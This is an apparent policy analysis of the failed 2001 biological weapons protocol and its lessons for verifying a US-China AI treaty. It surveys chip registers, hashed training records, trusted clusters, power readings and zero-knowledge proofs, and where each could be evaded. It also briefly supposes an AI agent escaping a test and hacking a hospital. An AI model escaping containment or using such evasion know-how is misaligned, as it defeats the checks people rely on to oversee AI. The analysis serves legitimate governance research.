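Neither list includes the rules on confidentiality. Secrecy still mattered in the disputes over declarations, visits and investigations, because those provisions determined what outsiders could see. But definitions, exports and entry into force would have divided the group even if no company or laboratory had secrets to protect.

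The endorsements of Tóth's text by some fifty countries in late July are evidence to the contrary. Brazil spoke for 35 of them, from several regions. Iran, one of the countries behind the 4 May statement, now said it was ready to discuss the text, and Cuba said much the same. Ward described the talks that July as "in disarray," but since May the countries had come much closer to agreeing on which draft to use.

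Some of this support may have been insincere. Rissanen reported that some delegates suspected countries of rushing to praise the text to score "cheap points" before the expected American rejection. She also suggested that some governments later wanted to blame the United States to draw attention away from their own reluctance, which agrees with Borrie's view of the hard-liners.

India endorsed the text but still had much to bargain over. Sood (2001), in *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood, Permanent Representative of India*, said the text needed only "limited adjustments." But he wanted the protocol to address export controls, and he called the exemptions for biodefense programs, high-containment sites and production plants discriminatory. The United States had fought for some of those exemptions to protect its secrets, so any concession to India on biodefense would have made the text harder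 for Washington to accept.

Iran's position led to a similar conflict. In its reply to Mahley, Iran revealed that it was the delegation that had asked the group to delete all mention of company secrets. Iran thought he contradicted himself by insisting that the convention was not a trade treaty while wanting it to protect commercial information. The point was clever, but the United States would never have agreed to the deletion.

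Ward's claim that failure was inevitable still goes too far. By his own account, the chairman's drafts of the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties had survived similar attacks, though he thought the discontent was broader and deeper this time. He may be right, but governments never held the last round of bargaining, when they usually give up demands they don't expect to win.

Australia's response to Mahley was more balanced than Ward's argument or the endorsements. The Australian ambassador did not accept that the protocol would put security or company information at risk, and argued that it could make cheating harder. But the ambassador said the outcome of the talks depended on "much more" than the American position, because other delegations disagreed among themselves and some had never shown any urgency.

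### What might have changed the outcome

If American companies had not objected to inspections, the United States would probably still have rejected the protocol. It would have had one less reason to limit visits, and Tóth might have had a stronger text to offer. Officials would then have found it harder to say that visits would reveal nothing. But the problem of undeclared sites and the risk to biodefense would have remained.

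The behavior of American allies supports this conclusion. Several had large drug industries to protect, yet the European Union told the group on 26 July that it did not share the American view that the text's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The comparison is imperfect because the American biotechnology industry was the largest in the world. Still, if protecting company secrets had been enough to make a government reject the text, at least one of these allies should have rejected it too.

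Removing the secret biodefense work would probably have made more difference, though that depends largely on how much of it is removed. Without the three projects that the Times disclosed, the United States would still have had the largest biodefense program of any country in the talks, and officials would still have feared revealing its weaknesses to enemies. If the country had kept no biodefense secrets at all, declarations would have done it very little harm. Mahley could not have called the risk "unbearable," and the Defense Department and the CIA would have lost their strongest reason to object.

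The United States' allies also had drug companies to protect, but they had smaller biodefense programs, and they accepted the text. This suggests that biodefense secrets mattered more than company secrets in the US decision to reject it. It is not proof, because the allies also set a lower standard for what verification should achieve, and there are too few countries to separate the effects of the two differences.

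A different administration is the change most likely to have prevented the US rejection of the protocol on 25 July. In 1996 President Clinton told the UN General Assembly that governments should aim to finish strengthening the convention by 1998. His officials shared many of the concerns that Mahley later listed, dealt with the same industry and ran secret biodefense projects, but they kept negotiating until Clinton left office. A successor who shared his outlook would probably have asked Tóth for changes and continued the talks.

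This would not have guaranteed American consent. Rosenberg, a critic of the Bush administration, wrote that competing agencies had been almost deadlocked throughout the six years of talks because Clinton's White House paid too little attention to them. Obama's refusal in 2009 to return to a protocol suggests that both parties had doubts. But Obama would have had to restart talks that had ended eight years earlier, while a president in 2001 only needed to continue them.

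A President who supported the protocol would also have needed the Senate's approval to ratify it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention only after the Clinton administration accepted 28 conditions on how the United States would carry it out, and Clinton never secured ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty he signed in 1996. Pearson and colleagues criticized the executive branch for doing little to prepare the Senate for a biological protocol. If the Senate had refused, the United States would have stayed out, but the Ad Hoc Group would already have adopted the text, and the protocol could have entered into force among other states.

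### From the American decision to the collapse

Secrecy was one of several causes of the American decision. Concern about biodefense and, to a lesser extent, about company information made officials less willing to accept a protocol they already expected to be ineffective. The arrival of an administration with little faith in arms treaties best explains why these long-standing objections led to an outright rejection in 2001.

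The American rejection ended the talks because other governments chose to stop rather than "do a Kyoto," as Rissanen put it, and complete an agreement without the United States. Some diplomats wanted the large American biotechnology industry inside the system and expected China and Russia to stay out if the United States did, which would have left only the protocol's supporters to monitor one another. The size of its industry gave the United States more secrets to lose and also made its participation essential.

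Efforts to protect secrets had also hurt the talks before July. Rosenberg and Ward, who disagreed about almost everything else, both thought that the split between the United States and its allies had weakened the West against the other blocs. Rosenberg added that Tóth's concessions to the Americans made it harder for him to resist other countries' demands. Ward traced the split to a dispute over whether the protocol could follow the chemical model, but some of the American demands that contributed to it, such as the limits on biodefense declarations, were meant to protect secrets. To that extent, secrecy made it harder for the West to resist the Russian and Iranian demands that Ward considered fatal.

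## What AI companies and governments would want to keep secret under a treaty

The secrets that inspectors might expose under an AI treaty depend on what governments agree to limit. No treaty yet limits how powerful AI systems can become, but one could cover very large training runs, dangerous capabilities or the use of AI to do AI research.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, build a model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, a process called a training run. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every run above a set amount of computation and let monitors follow it. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, chose this example because it is demanding but specific enough to show what monitors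 would have to see. The other two limits would require different information.

| What the treaty limits | What an inspector would need to know |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | How many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily and how long the company uses them, and whether several smaller runs belong together |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks | How the model performs in tests, preferably without its safeguards, and whether the company uses the same model that inspectors tested |
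| Automated AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors | Which projects people and AI systems are working on, how much computing power each project gets, and what the experiments are for |

Verifying a limit on training runs would probably require the least access. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. Large data centers are also hard to hide because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity.

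But a limit on computation may not work for long. Daley points out that better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computation, and that a finished model can gain new abilities by computing for longer on each question. Governments might then want to limit capabilities or research directly, so inspectors would have to look much further into a company's work and could expose more of its secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections," in which human auditors would monitor everything a laboratory did.

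### Company secrets

**Model weights.** A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Seeing them briefly does no harm, because nobody can memorize a useful part of them. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could send it out of the building in about 27 minutes.

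A model's weights resemble a drug company's production strain, but they are easier to protect from a visitor. A few stolen cells are enough to regrow a strain, while a thief who copied a hundredth of the weights would not have a working model. Inspectors checking the size of a training run would not need the weights. Inspectors testing a model's capabilities would need to use the model, but they could do so on the company's computers.

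Using a model can still reveal something about it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A rival can already do this with any model the public can use, so a few thousand test questions from inspectors would add little risk. The risk is greater for an unreleased model, because competitors have no other way to query it.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely. Stealing the best American model would close the present gap at once, but the thief would still have to learn how to build the next one.

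**Training methods** could leak through a line on a whiteboard or the name of a job in a log, and guards can't stop a visitor from remembering what they read. An engineer who learns that one kind of practice problem improved a model and two others failed can skip the failed experiments, just as Mahley feared a drug company's rivals would. A limit on automated research would put these methods at the greatest risk, because inspectors would have to understand the experiments to judge whether the treaty allowed them.

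Many methods leak without inspectors. ChinaTalk mentions spies, blog posts about promising techniques, and ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all frontier developers in both countries probably already understand the general relationship between computing power, data, model design and capability. If so, publishing measurements of that relationship would do little to change the balance between the two countries. That argument is reasonable for general knowledge, but it does not cover the details of how one company trained its latest model.

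ChinaTalk attributes seven months to following, which also shows that leaked knowledge is valuable, and an inspector from a rival country could become another source of it. But a training method soon loses much of its value because competitors find it or something better, whereas a drug company may use a production strain for as long as the drug sells. A treaty organization could protect training methods by holding back its inspectors' reports for six months, but the reports would then come too late to warn anyone about a dangerous model.

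**Training data.** A competitor would need a copy of a company's data to use it directly, and the files are much too large to memorize. But even a glimpse can harm the company if it shows where the data came from. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers can save money by training on the same specialized datasets and practice environments as American developers. A competitor that saw a list of suppliers would know which datasets and environments to buy.

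**Computing capacity and plans.** These secrets are vulnerable to inference, much like the capacity of a vaccine plant. Suppose a treaty requires companies to declare any run of more than 10²⁶ operations. An inspector learns that a company used 100,000 chips for 90 days, at 40% of each chip's maximum speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the calculation is:

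100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The run was about three times the limit. But a competitor could use the same figures to estimate roughly how ambitious the new model is. If an hour on one chip costs two dollars, the competitor could also work out that the company spent about $430 million on the run. The run's end date suggests when a product might go on sale.

Outsiders can estimate a data center's size from satellite images and its power supply, but they cannot easily see how a company divides its chips among training new models, running experiments and serving customers. That division reveals the company's plans. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory trains models, especially if a rival combined them with information about hiring, publications and deliveries. A rival could also store the reports and analyze them years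 later with better AI.

Monitoring training runs would therefore require some of the information that is hardest to disguise, but not the model weights, which are a frontier developer's most valuable asset. A company could still have a serious objection to the inspection even if its weights stayed secret.

### Government secrets

Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who asked what every chip was doing could learn which sites did classified work. The inspector might also learn how fast a country could switch its computing power to military use, and what would slow it down.

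Governments could exempt classified computing, but that would recreate Mahley's dilemma over biodefense laboratories. If the data center in the earlier example reserved 30,000 of its 100,000 chips for secret work, those chips alone, running at the same speed, would pass the treaty's limit in about 97 days. The government could therefore break the treaty there if inspectors were kept out, but letting them in would reveal something about the secret work.

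Capability tests would create a different problem for military and intelligence agencies. In spring 2026, the American frontier developer Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), people in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals. A government that used such a model to find flaws in foreign software would want to keep those flaws secret. Revealing them even briefly could make them useless, because the software's owner could repair each one as soon as someone pointed it out.

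The same test could also expose a government's weaknesses. If a model broke into copies of American power company networks, a foreign inspector who saw the results would know which networks to attack. The concern about biodefense was similar, because the damaging secret there was that a vaccine might fail. A test on artificial networks would reveal less about these weaknesses, but it might also be a poorer measure of what the model could do in the real world.

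Governments and companies would both want to hide how they guard data centers. An inspector who saw the network connections, the guards' routines and the controls for power and cooling could help someone sabotage the site or steal the model weights later, even if the inspector never asked for the weights.

China would have additional reasons to hide its chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, and ChinaTalk lists smuggling among the ways they still obtain American ones. A full inventory could reveal smuggled chips and lead Washington to close the smuggling routes. It would also show how far Chinese manufacturers had caught up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that they were "probably many years behind," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Beijing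 could therefore have strong reasons to refuse an inventory even if it was fully complying with an AI treaty.

### What companies have agreed to show

AI companies have publicly been more welcoming to verification than PhRMA was. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier," suggests that the industry would not oppose every kind of treaty. But a company can ask for research on such tools without revealing any secrets, and would have to reveal some only when inspectors came to use them.

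In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could see a model before its release and talk to the people who made it, which is more access than Tóth's draft would have guaranteed to a visitor at a drug plant. But the companies can withdraw their pledges, and the White House Accord, which several AI companies have signed, is also voluntary.

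Even if the companies keep these promises, admitting a domestic evaluator is a much smaller step than admitting an inspector from a rival state. A company can help choose the evaluator, require a confidentiality agreement and sue if the evaluator breaks it. An inspector sent by the Chinese government would answer to that government, and an American company would have little hope of winning damages from it. The evaluator's experience could show whether an outsider can understand a laboratory's work without disrupting it, but not whether a company's secrets would be safe with an inspector whose government wanted them.

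Companies also publish some information that the law doesn't require. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that since 2019 it has become common for them to issue "system cards," which describe a model's capabilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding incident reports and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Companies might agree to this to avoid stricter laws. But Noahpinion urges them to "reestablish" a norm of sharing technical information, which implies that they have become more secretive about some of their work.

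Binding laws require more but still allow some secrecy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act also allows redactions for trade secrets.

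The duty to explain a redaction has a similar purpose to managed access in the biological protocol. It makes a company account for what it withholds, so that a reader can at least tell whether it has left out a recipe or a safety test. Unlike an inspector, however, a reader of a published document cannot ask to see the evidence in another form.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more access to companies' information. The European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, evaluate a model, including by asking for access to its source code. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. The Commission made requests for information in August 2026.

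The Commission is a foreign authority to an American developer, so this law is closer to international inspection than the state laws are. But the bargain is more like the one between drug companies and the FDA, because a developer that complies can sell its model to hundreds of millions of Europeans and can challenge the Commission in the European courts.

### The talks between the United States and China

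The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would be the most important members of any AI treaty. Their officials have discussed AI risks since 2023 but so far have mostly agreed to keep talking.

The first meeting between the United States and China dedicated to AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American fears about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap." The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

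The quarrel resembled the dispute over the Australia Group's export controls in the biological talks. This quarrel makes secrecy harder to negotiate. If China believes Washington wants to slow its progress, it will suspect that American inspectors have come to find out which restrictions are working.

The Trump administration had shown little interest in dialogue with China on AI until Mythos alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing in the spring of 2026. After President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing that May, China announced talks on AI as a formal result of the summit. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reported that the US did not at first issue a matching statement, and warned that disputes over access, verification and security could easily damage the talks.

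The two presidents met again in Washington in September. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which was to meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, also described regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits.

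Even an incident channel could expose secrets. Suppose an American AI agent, a program that acts on its own, escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. To help the hospital, American officials might have to explain which flaw the agent used, which would tell Chinese officials something about the agent's abilities. China might not want to admit the break-in if the hospital's network also served the army.

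Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the survival of the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He also said each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

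On 10 November, Bessent outlined US goals for the next meeting. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. This agenda posed little threat to either side's secrets, because a government can describe its testing methods without letting anyone check whether it uses them.

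Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. The Straits Times quoted Bessent as calling this understanding very important. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult because an inspector would have to see how an army makes decisions in wartime, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

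Trump sent mixed signals about further limits. In Shenzhen he rejected any global regulation that might control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The day after he met Xi, he told reporters in Washington that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

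The two statements are compatible if Trump wants a bargain between two leaders rather than an international organization. Such a bargain could still include inspections, as the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow did. But by late November 2026, neither government had announced verification as a topic for the dialogue. The agenda was closer to the voluntary information exchange of 1986 than to the protocol of 2001.

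### What researchers conclude from earlier treaties

Several researchers have compared a possible AI treaty with older security agreements, and most treat the conflict between transparency and secrecy as a central problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sensitive exports. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, and that governments would probably accept more transparency if they saw a greater danger. It also suggests that governments could justifiably protect the weights of highly dangerous models and some algorithmic insights.

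The study's account of the biological protocol is less reliable. It attributes the American rejection to concern about proprietary information in one place and to the weakness of the proposed verification in another. Mahley gave both reasons, but readers who saw only the first would conclude that better protection for company secrets might have saved the protocol. The study also attributes the 2001 draft to the VEREX experts, who had finished their work in 1993.

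The nuclear examples in the same study show that rivals can accept inspectors at very sensitive sites. The first START treaty, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let each side keep inspectors around the clock at certain facilities of the other. They could examine any vehicle or container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. The later New START treaty dropped the permanent inspectors and relied on periodic inspections and exchanges of data. Russia stopped the inspections in 2022.

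START is encouraging for an AI treaty because two enemies let each other inspect military sites. But a missile is large, and an inspector can look for it without learning how its guidance system works. Daley draws on a comparison of missile silos and biotechnology by the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Unlike fermenters, silos are easy to recognize and stand apart from civilian industry.

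Daley places AI computing between the two. Data centers are easier to find than a small biological laboratory, but once inside, an inspector faces the same mixture of permitted, forbidden and secret work as in a drug plant. This suggests that undeclared sites would be less of a problem for an AI treaty than for the protocol, at least while frontier training needs huge numbers of chips. There would still be much the same conflict over what inspectors could see at declared sites.

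Daley also draws on earlier research by Andrew Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because a state needs enough access to know whether its rival is cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a war. Daley thinks AI makes this worse because trying to solve one part of the problem can aggravate another. If a company fears what a rival could infer from its data, it will release less. The rival will then be less certain that the company is complying and will ask for more access. Better analysis can help the rival detect cheating, but it also lets the rival infer more, which gives the company more reason to withhold data.

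A similar dispute narrowed the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have helped tell underground explosions from earthquakes, but they could also have spied. The two sides did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Negotiators could narrow an AI treaty in the same way, for instance by covering only what satellites and power meters can detect.

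A treaty would face obstacles besides secrecy. Daley admits that his proposal assumes both countries want early warning of each other's advances. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, even if the treaty protected its secrets well.

Krawec examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses to judge whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. The easiest to copy was a database of public information, which wouldn't require any company's consent. An inventory of every chip and other piece of hardware in a data center was among the hardest. Krawec proposes keeping these inventories confidential, as the IAEA does with governments' declarations, but no international body has the power to demand the inventories.

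The IAEA owes much of its success to comparing what a government reports with what inspectors find and with public information. Daley's warning about inference applies to this kind of comparison. An inventory that reveals little by itself might reveal much more to an analyst who also had inspection reports, shipping records and job advertisements. The confidentiality rules would have to cover the combined file as well as each document in it.

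In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues consider what the two countries could check together. They think verification could allow more cooperation on shared dangers, but say that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, with companies and public authorities involved. Daley also wants joint tests before negotiators commit to positions. He cites a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to detect nuclear explosions, work that later became part of the verification system of the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty. He warns that AI is changing too quickly for governments to take that long again.

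## Ways to check AI rules without revealing secrets

In the biological protocol, managed access protected a company's secrets by limiting what inspectors could see. Several proposals for verifying AI rules would instead have a computer examine all the secret data and give inspectors only the result. If this worked, a company could answer an inspector's question completely without giving a rival anything to copy.

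*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design. AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. The company would keep records of every training run to show which run had produced each copy. Countries that make chips would track them from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Shavit presented the design as a set of engineering problems still to be solved.

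Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, broke verification down into four questions:

- Did the company train and run its models as it declared?
- Do the declared models, data and code obey the rules?
- Did the declared data centers do any large-scale work that the company left out?
- Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large number of scattered chips?

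A violator has to evade only one of these checks, so a treaty is about as strong as its weakest check. The table lists the main methods and what each would reveal.

| Method | What goes in | What the verifier learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Locations, types and serial numbers | How much computing power a country has, and where | What the chips are doing |
| Commitment and re-running | A code for each stage of a training run, then the data and weights for a few stages | Whether the company's record is accurate | The data and weights, if the re-run takes place somewhere both sides trust |
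| Power and network readings | Measurements from meters and cables | Roughly what kind of work the chips did, and how much | Weights, data and methods |
| Jointly trusted facility | Models, data and code | A yes or no | Everything else |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same material, which never leaves the company | That one particular claim is true | Everything else |
| On-chip reporting | Logs that the chips make of their own work | What the chips ran, or only whether it was allowed | Weights and data, if the chip's security holds |

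### Counting chips and data centers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that starts with a register of AI chips. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people. Each country would have 120 days to list every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would report each cluster's location, its chips' types and serial numbers, and how the chips are connected. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

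Inspectors could check the register by visiting a random sample of sites and reading serial numbers. They could also compare the register with factory records, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to the process.

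Listing data centers is the most mature of the methods, since it needs little new technology. It also has a precedent in nuclear arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments that accepted those disclosures could probably accept a list of data centers.

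The register fails if chips never enter it. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips when Shavit proposed tracking them in 2023, and they have sold millions since. China is also developing its own chip supply chain. Even a complete register doesn't show what the chips are doing, so a country could declare all its chips and still train a forbidden model.

### Committing to a training record

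A verifier can check a training run without watching it by asking the company to commit to a record of the run and then testing parts of that record. The commitment uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. A company that hands over the hash can therefore keep the file secret, but can't change it later without the verifier noticing. The company would add a random number to each file before hashing it, so that a verifier who guessed the contents could not confirm the guess.

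Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a data center that performs 10²⁰ operations a second. The run takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The company divides it into 50,000 segments of 100 seconds. After every segment, it saves the weights and gives the verifier a hash of the weights, data and code. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the whole run total only 1.6 megabytes.

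Now suppose the company has misreported 1% of the segments. It claims to have trained the model on medical text throughout, but in 500 of the segments it trained the model to break into computer networks. When the run is over, the verifier picks 300 segments at random and trains the model again on the data the company declared for them. If a segment is honest, the new weights should match the ones the company committed to. The chance that all 300 happen to be honest is:

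0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. The company can't prepare for the test, because it committed to the record before anyone chose the segments.

Misreporting is much harder to catch when it affects fewer segments. If the company misreported only 0.1% of them, 300 re-runs would have a 26% chance of finding a misreported segment, and the verifier would need about 3,000 re-runs for a 95% chance.

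The 300 segments contain 0.6% of the original computation, so a facility with a hundredth of the data center's speed could re-run them in about 35 days. Shorter segments would reduce the work further, because the chance of catching a lie depends on how many segments the verifier tests, not on their length. With ten-second segments, the same facility would need three and a half days, but the company would have to save the weights 500,000 times instead of 50,000. For a two-terabyte model, that means storing a million terabytes instead of 100,000.

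The hashes are safe to hand over, but the verifier can't re-run a training segment from hashes alone. That requires the weights from the start of the segment, the data and the training code, so opening even one segment exposes the whole model as it stood at that moment. On average, the latest of 300 random segments comes 99.7% of the way through the run, so the verifier would have an almost finished model. A company would not send this to a rival government. The re-run therefore has to take place somewhere the company can be sure nothing leaks and the verifier can be sure nobody has faked the result.

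Re-running the training has other weaknesses. Repeating the same training on different chips can produce slightly different weights, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match, and a violator may be able to hide small changes within the margin. A company might also invent a convincing record of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues list better tests for faked data and code among the unsolved research problems. The method also checks only the training that the company has declared, so it would miss a secret run on other chips.

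### A facility that both sides trust

Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" that could do the re-running. The verifier would supply and operate the chips, so it could trust the results. The company would control the building that housed them. Its guards would search everyone who left, block cables and radio signals, and watch the operators at work. The company's model, data and code would go into the cluster, and only an answer in an agreed form would come out, such as "yes, all 300 segments matched."

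A yes-or-no answer is one bit of information, while a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. A thousand answers would fill only 125 bytes, so nobody could steal the model this way. But if a verifier asked whether the company had used a particular training method, a single yes could save a competitor months of experiments. The company would therefore need a say in what the verifier asks, as well as a limit on the number of questions.

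This creates a conflict when the facility tests what a model can do. A company that sees the test questions in advance can train the model to pass, but one that doesn't may suspect the questions are designed to extract secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could inspect the testing program beforehand while the verifier kept its questions encrypted. The program would run the model on the questions without giving access to its weights.

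If the test returned a "no," the verifier would have reason to suspect a violation but no evidence to show other governments, and the company could blame a faulty test. Baker and colleagues propose increasingly strong responses, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. The company might then have to reveal some secrets to clear its name, much as a drug company would have had to under the protocol.

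The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested part of this idea in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. They ran safety tests on AI while keeping both sides' information confidential, using Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets an approved program combine encrypted data from several parties and release only the result. The pilot is good evidence that a developer and an evaluator who trust each other can work this way, but weak evidence that rival states could. A spy agency would try much harder to break the system, and Baker and colleagues expect that current versions could be hacked.

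A cluster that American and Chinese officials could secure together still has to be built. One difficulty is choosing its chips. Re-running a company's computation would be most accurate on the same kind of chip the company used, but a verifier may fear that a foreign chip contains a hidden function that falsifies results. Imitating the chip in software would avoid this, but could take about 10,000 times as much computation.

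### Power and network readings

A verifier might also be able to use meters on a data center's power supply and network cables to tell whether its chips are training a model or answering users' questions, without exposing any weights or data. Engineers call this workload classification. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data with one another when training a model than when answering questions.

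Baker and colleagues consider power monitoring too coarse to answer any of their four questions by itself. A permitted training run and a forbidden one can look the same on a power meter, and a violator could try to disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and colleagues suggest the blunter approach of connecting the chips with cables too slow for training, so that inspectors would only have to check the cables.

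More precise power readings could help a verifier account for all of a site's computing. The verifier would use them to estimate how much work the chips did and compare that with the work the company declared. Measurement error limits this method. If a site has 100,000 chips and the estimate is accurate to within 3%, the company could use the equivalent of 3,000 chips for secret work without exceeding the margin of error. Over the 58 days of the earlier example, those chips could perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft would allow.

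Baker and colleagues think that small margins might require millions of sensors, one on every chip. Devices that read the traffic between chips would reveal more, but the most thorough ones would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. They would also be useless if the traffic was encrypted and the company kept the key.

A more recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record evidence of what passes between a whole cluster and the outside world, instead of tapping individual chips. A verifier could then compare this evidence with the company's declarations. The method would not determine whether the declared work was legal, and it would not find hidden clusters.

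### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. Suppose a company has 40 projects and a treaty limits the total computing time it may use. The company commits to an undisclosed figure for each project, then proves that the figures add up to less than the limit. The verifier learns that the total is within the limit but not how much time any project received.

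In principle, a company could use the same kind of proof to show that a model was trained on a declared set of data. The proof would replace the jointly trusted facility, because the data and weights would never leave the company. But proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. If a proof took 1,000 times as much work as the training, proving the 58-day run would take about 159 years on the same machines.

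In 2023, Shavit ruled out cryptographic proofs for the largest training runs because they were too inefficient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still listed cryptographic proof of training compliance among tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade." Cryptographic proofs about simple totals are much more practical.

Even a perfect proof covers only what the company puts into it. If the company has a 41st project and leaves it out, the proof about the other 40 is still valid. A verifier would need to count chips or measure their power use to discover the missing project.

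### Reports from chips and from employees

Chips could also keep logs of their own work. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign its log with a secret key, so a verifier could detect any changes to the log. A stricter version would prevent the chip from working without a valid license.

Inspectors could read the logs from a random sample of chips instead of every log. If 1% of a company's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the segments.

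On-chip reporting could give the most detailed view of any method, but it depends on security that chips do not yet have. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. A government would have far greater resources. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling a chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

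China and the United States would also each have to trust reports from chips designed in the other country. Licenses are even riskier, because whoever issues them could shut down a rival's data centers. To reduce this danger, Baker and colleagues mention requiring several governments to approve any shutdown, or letting the verifier see each license but not block it.

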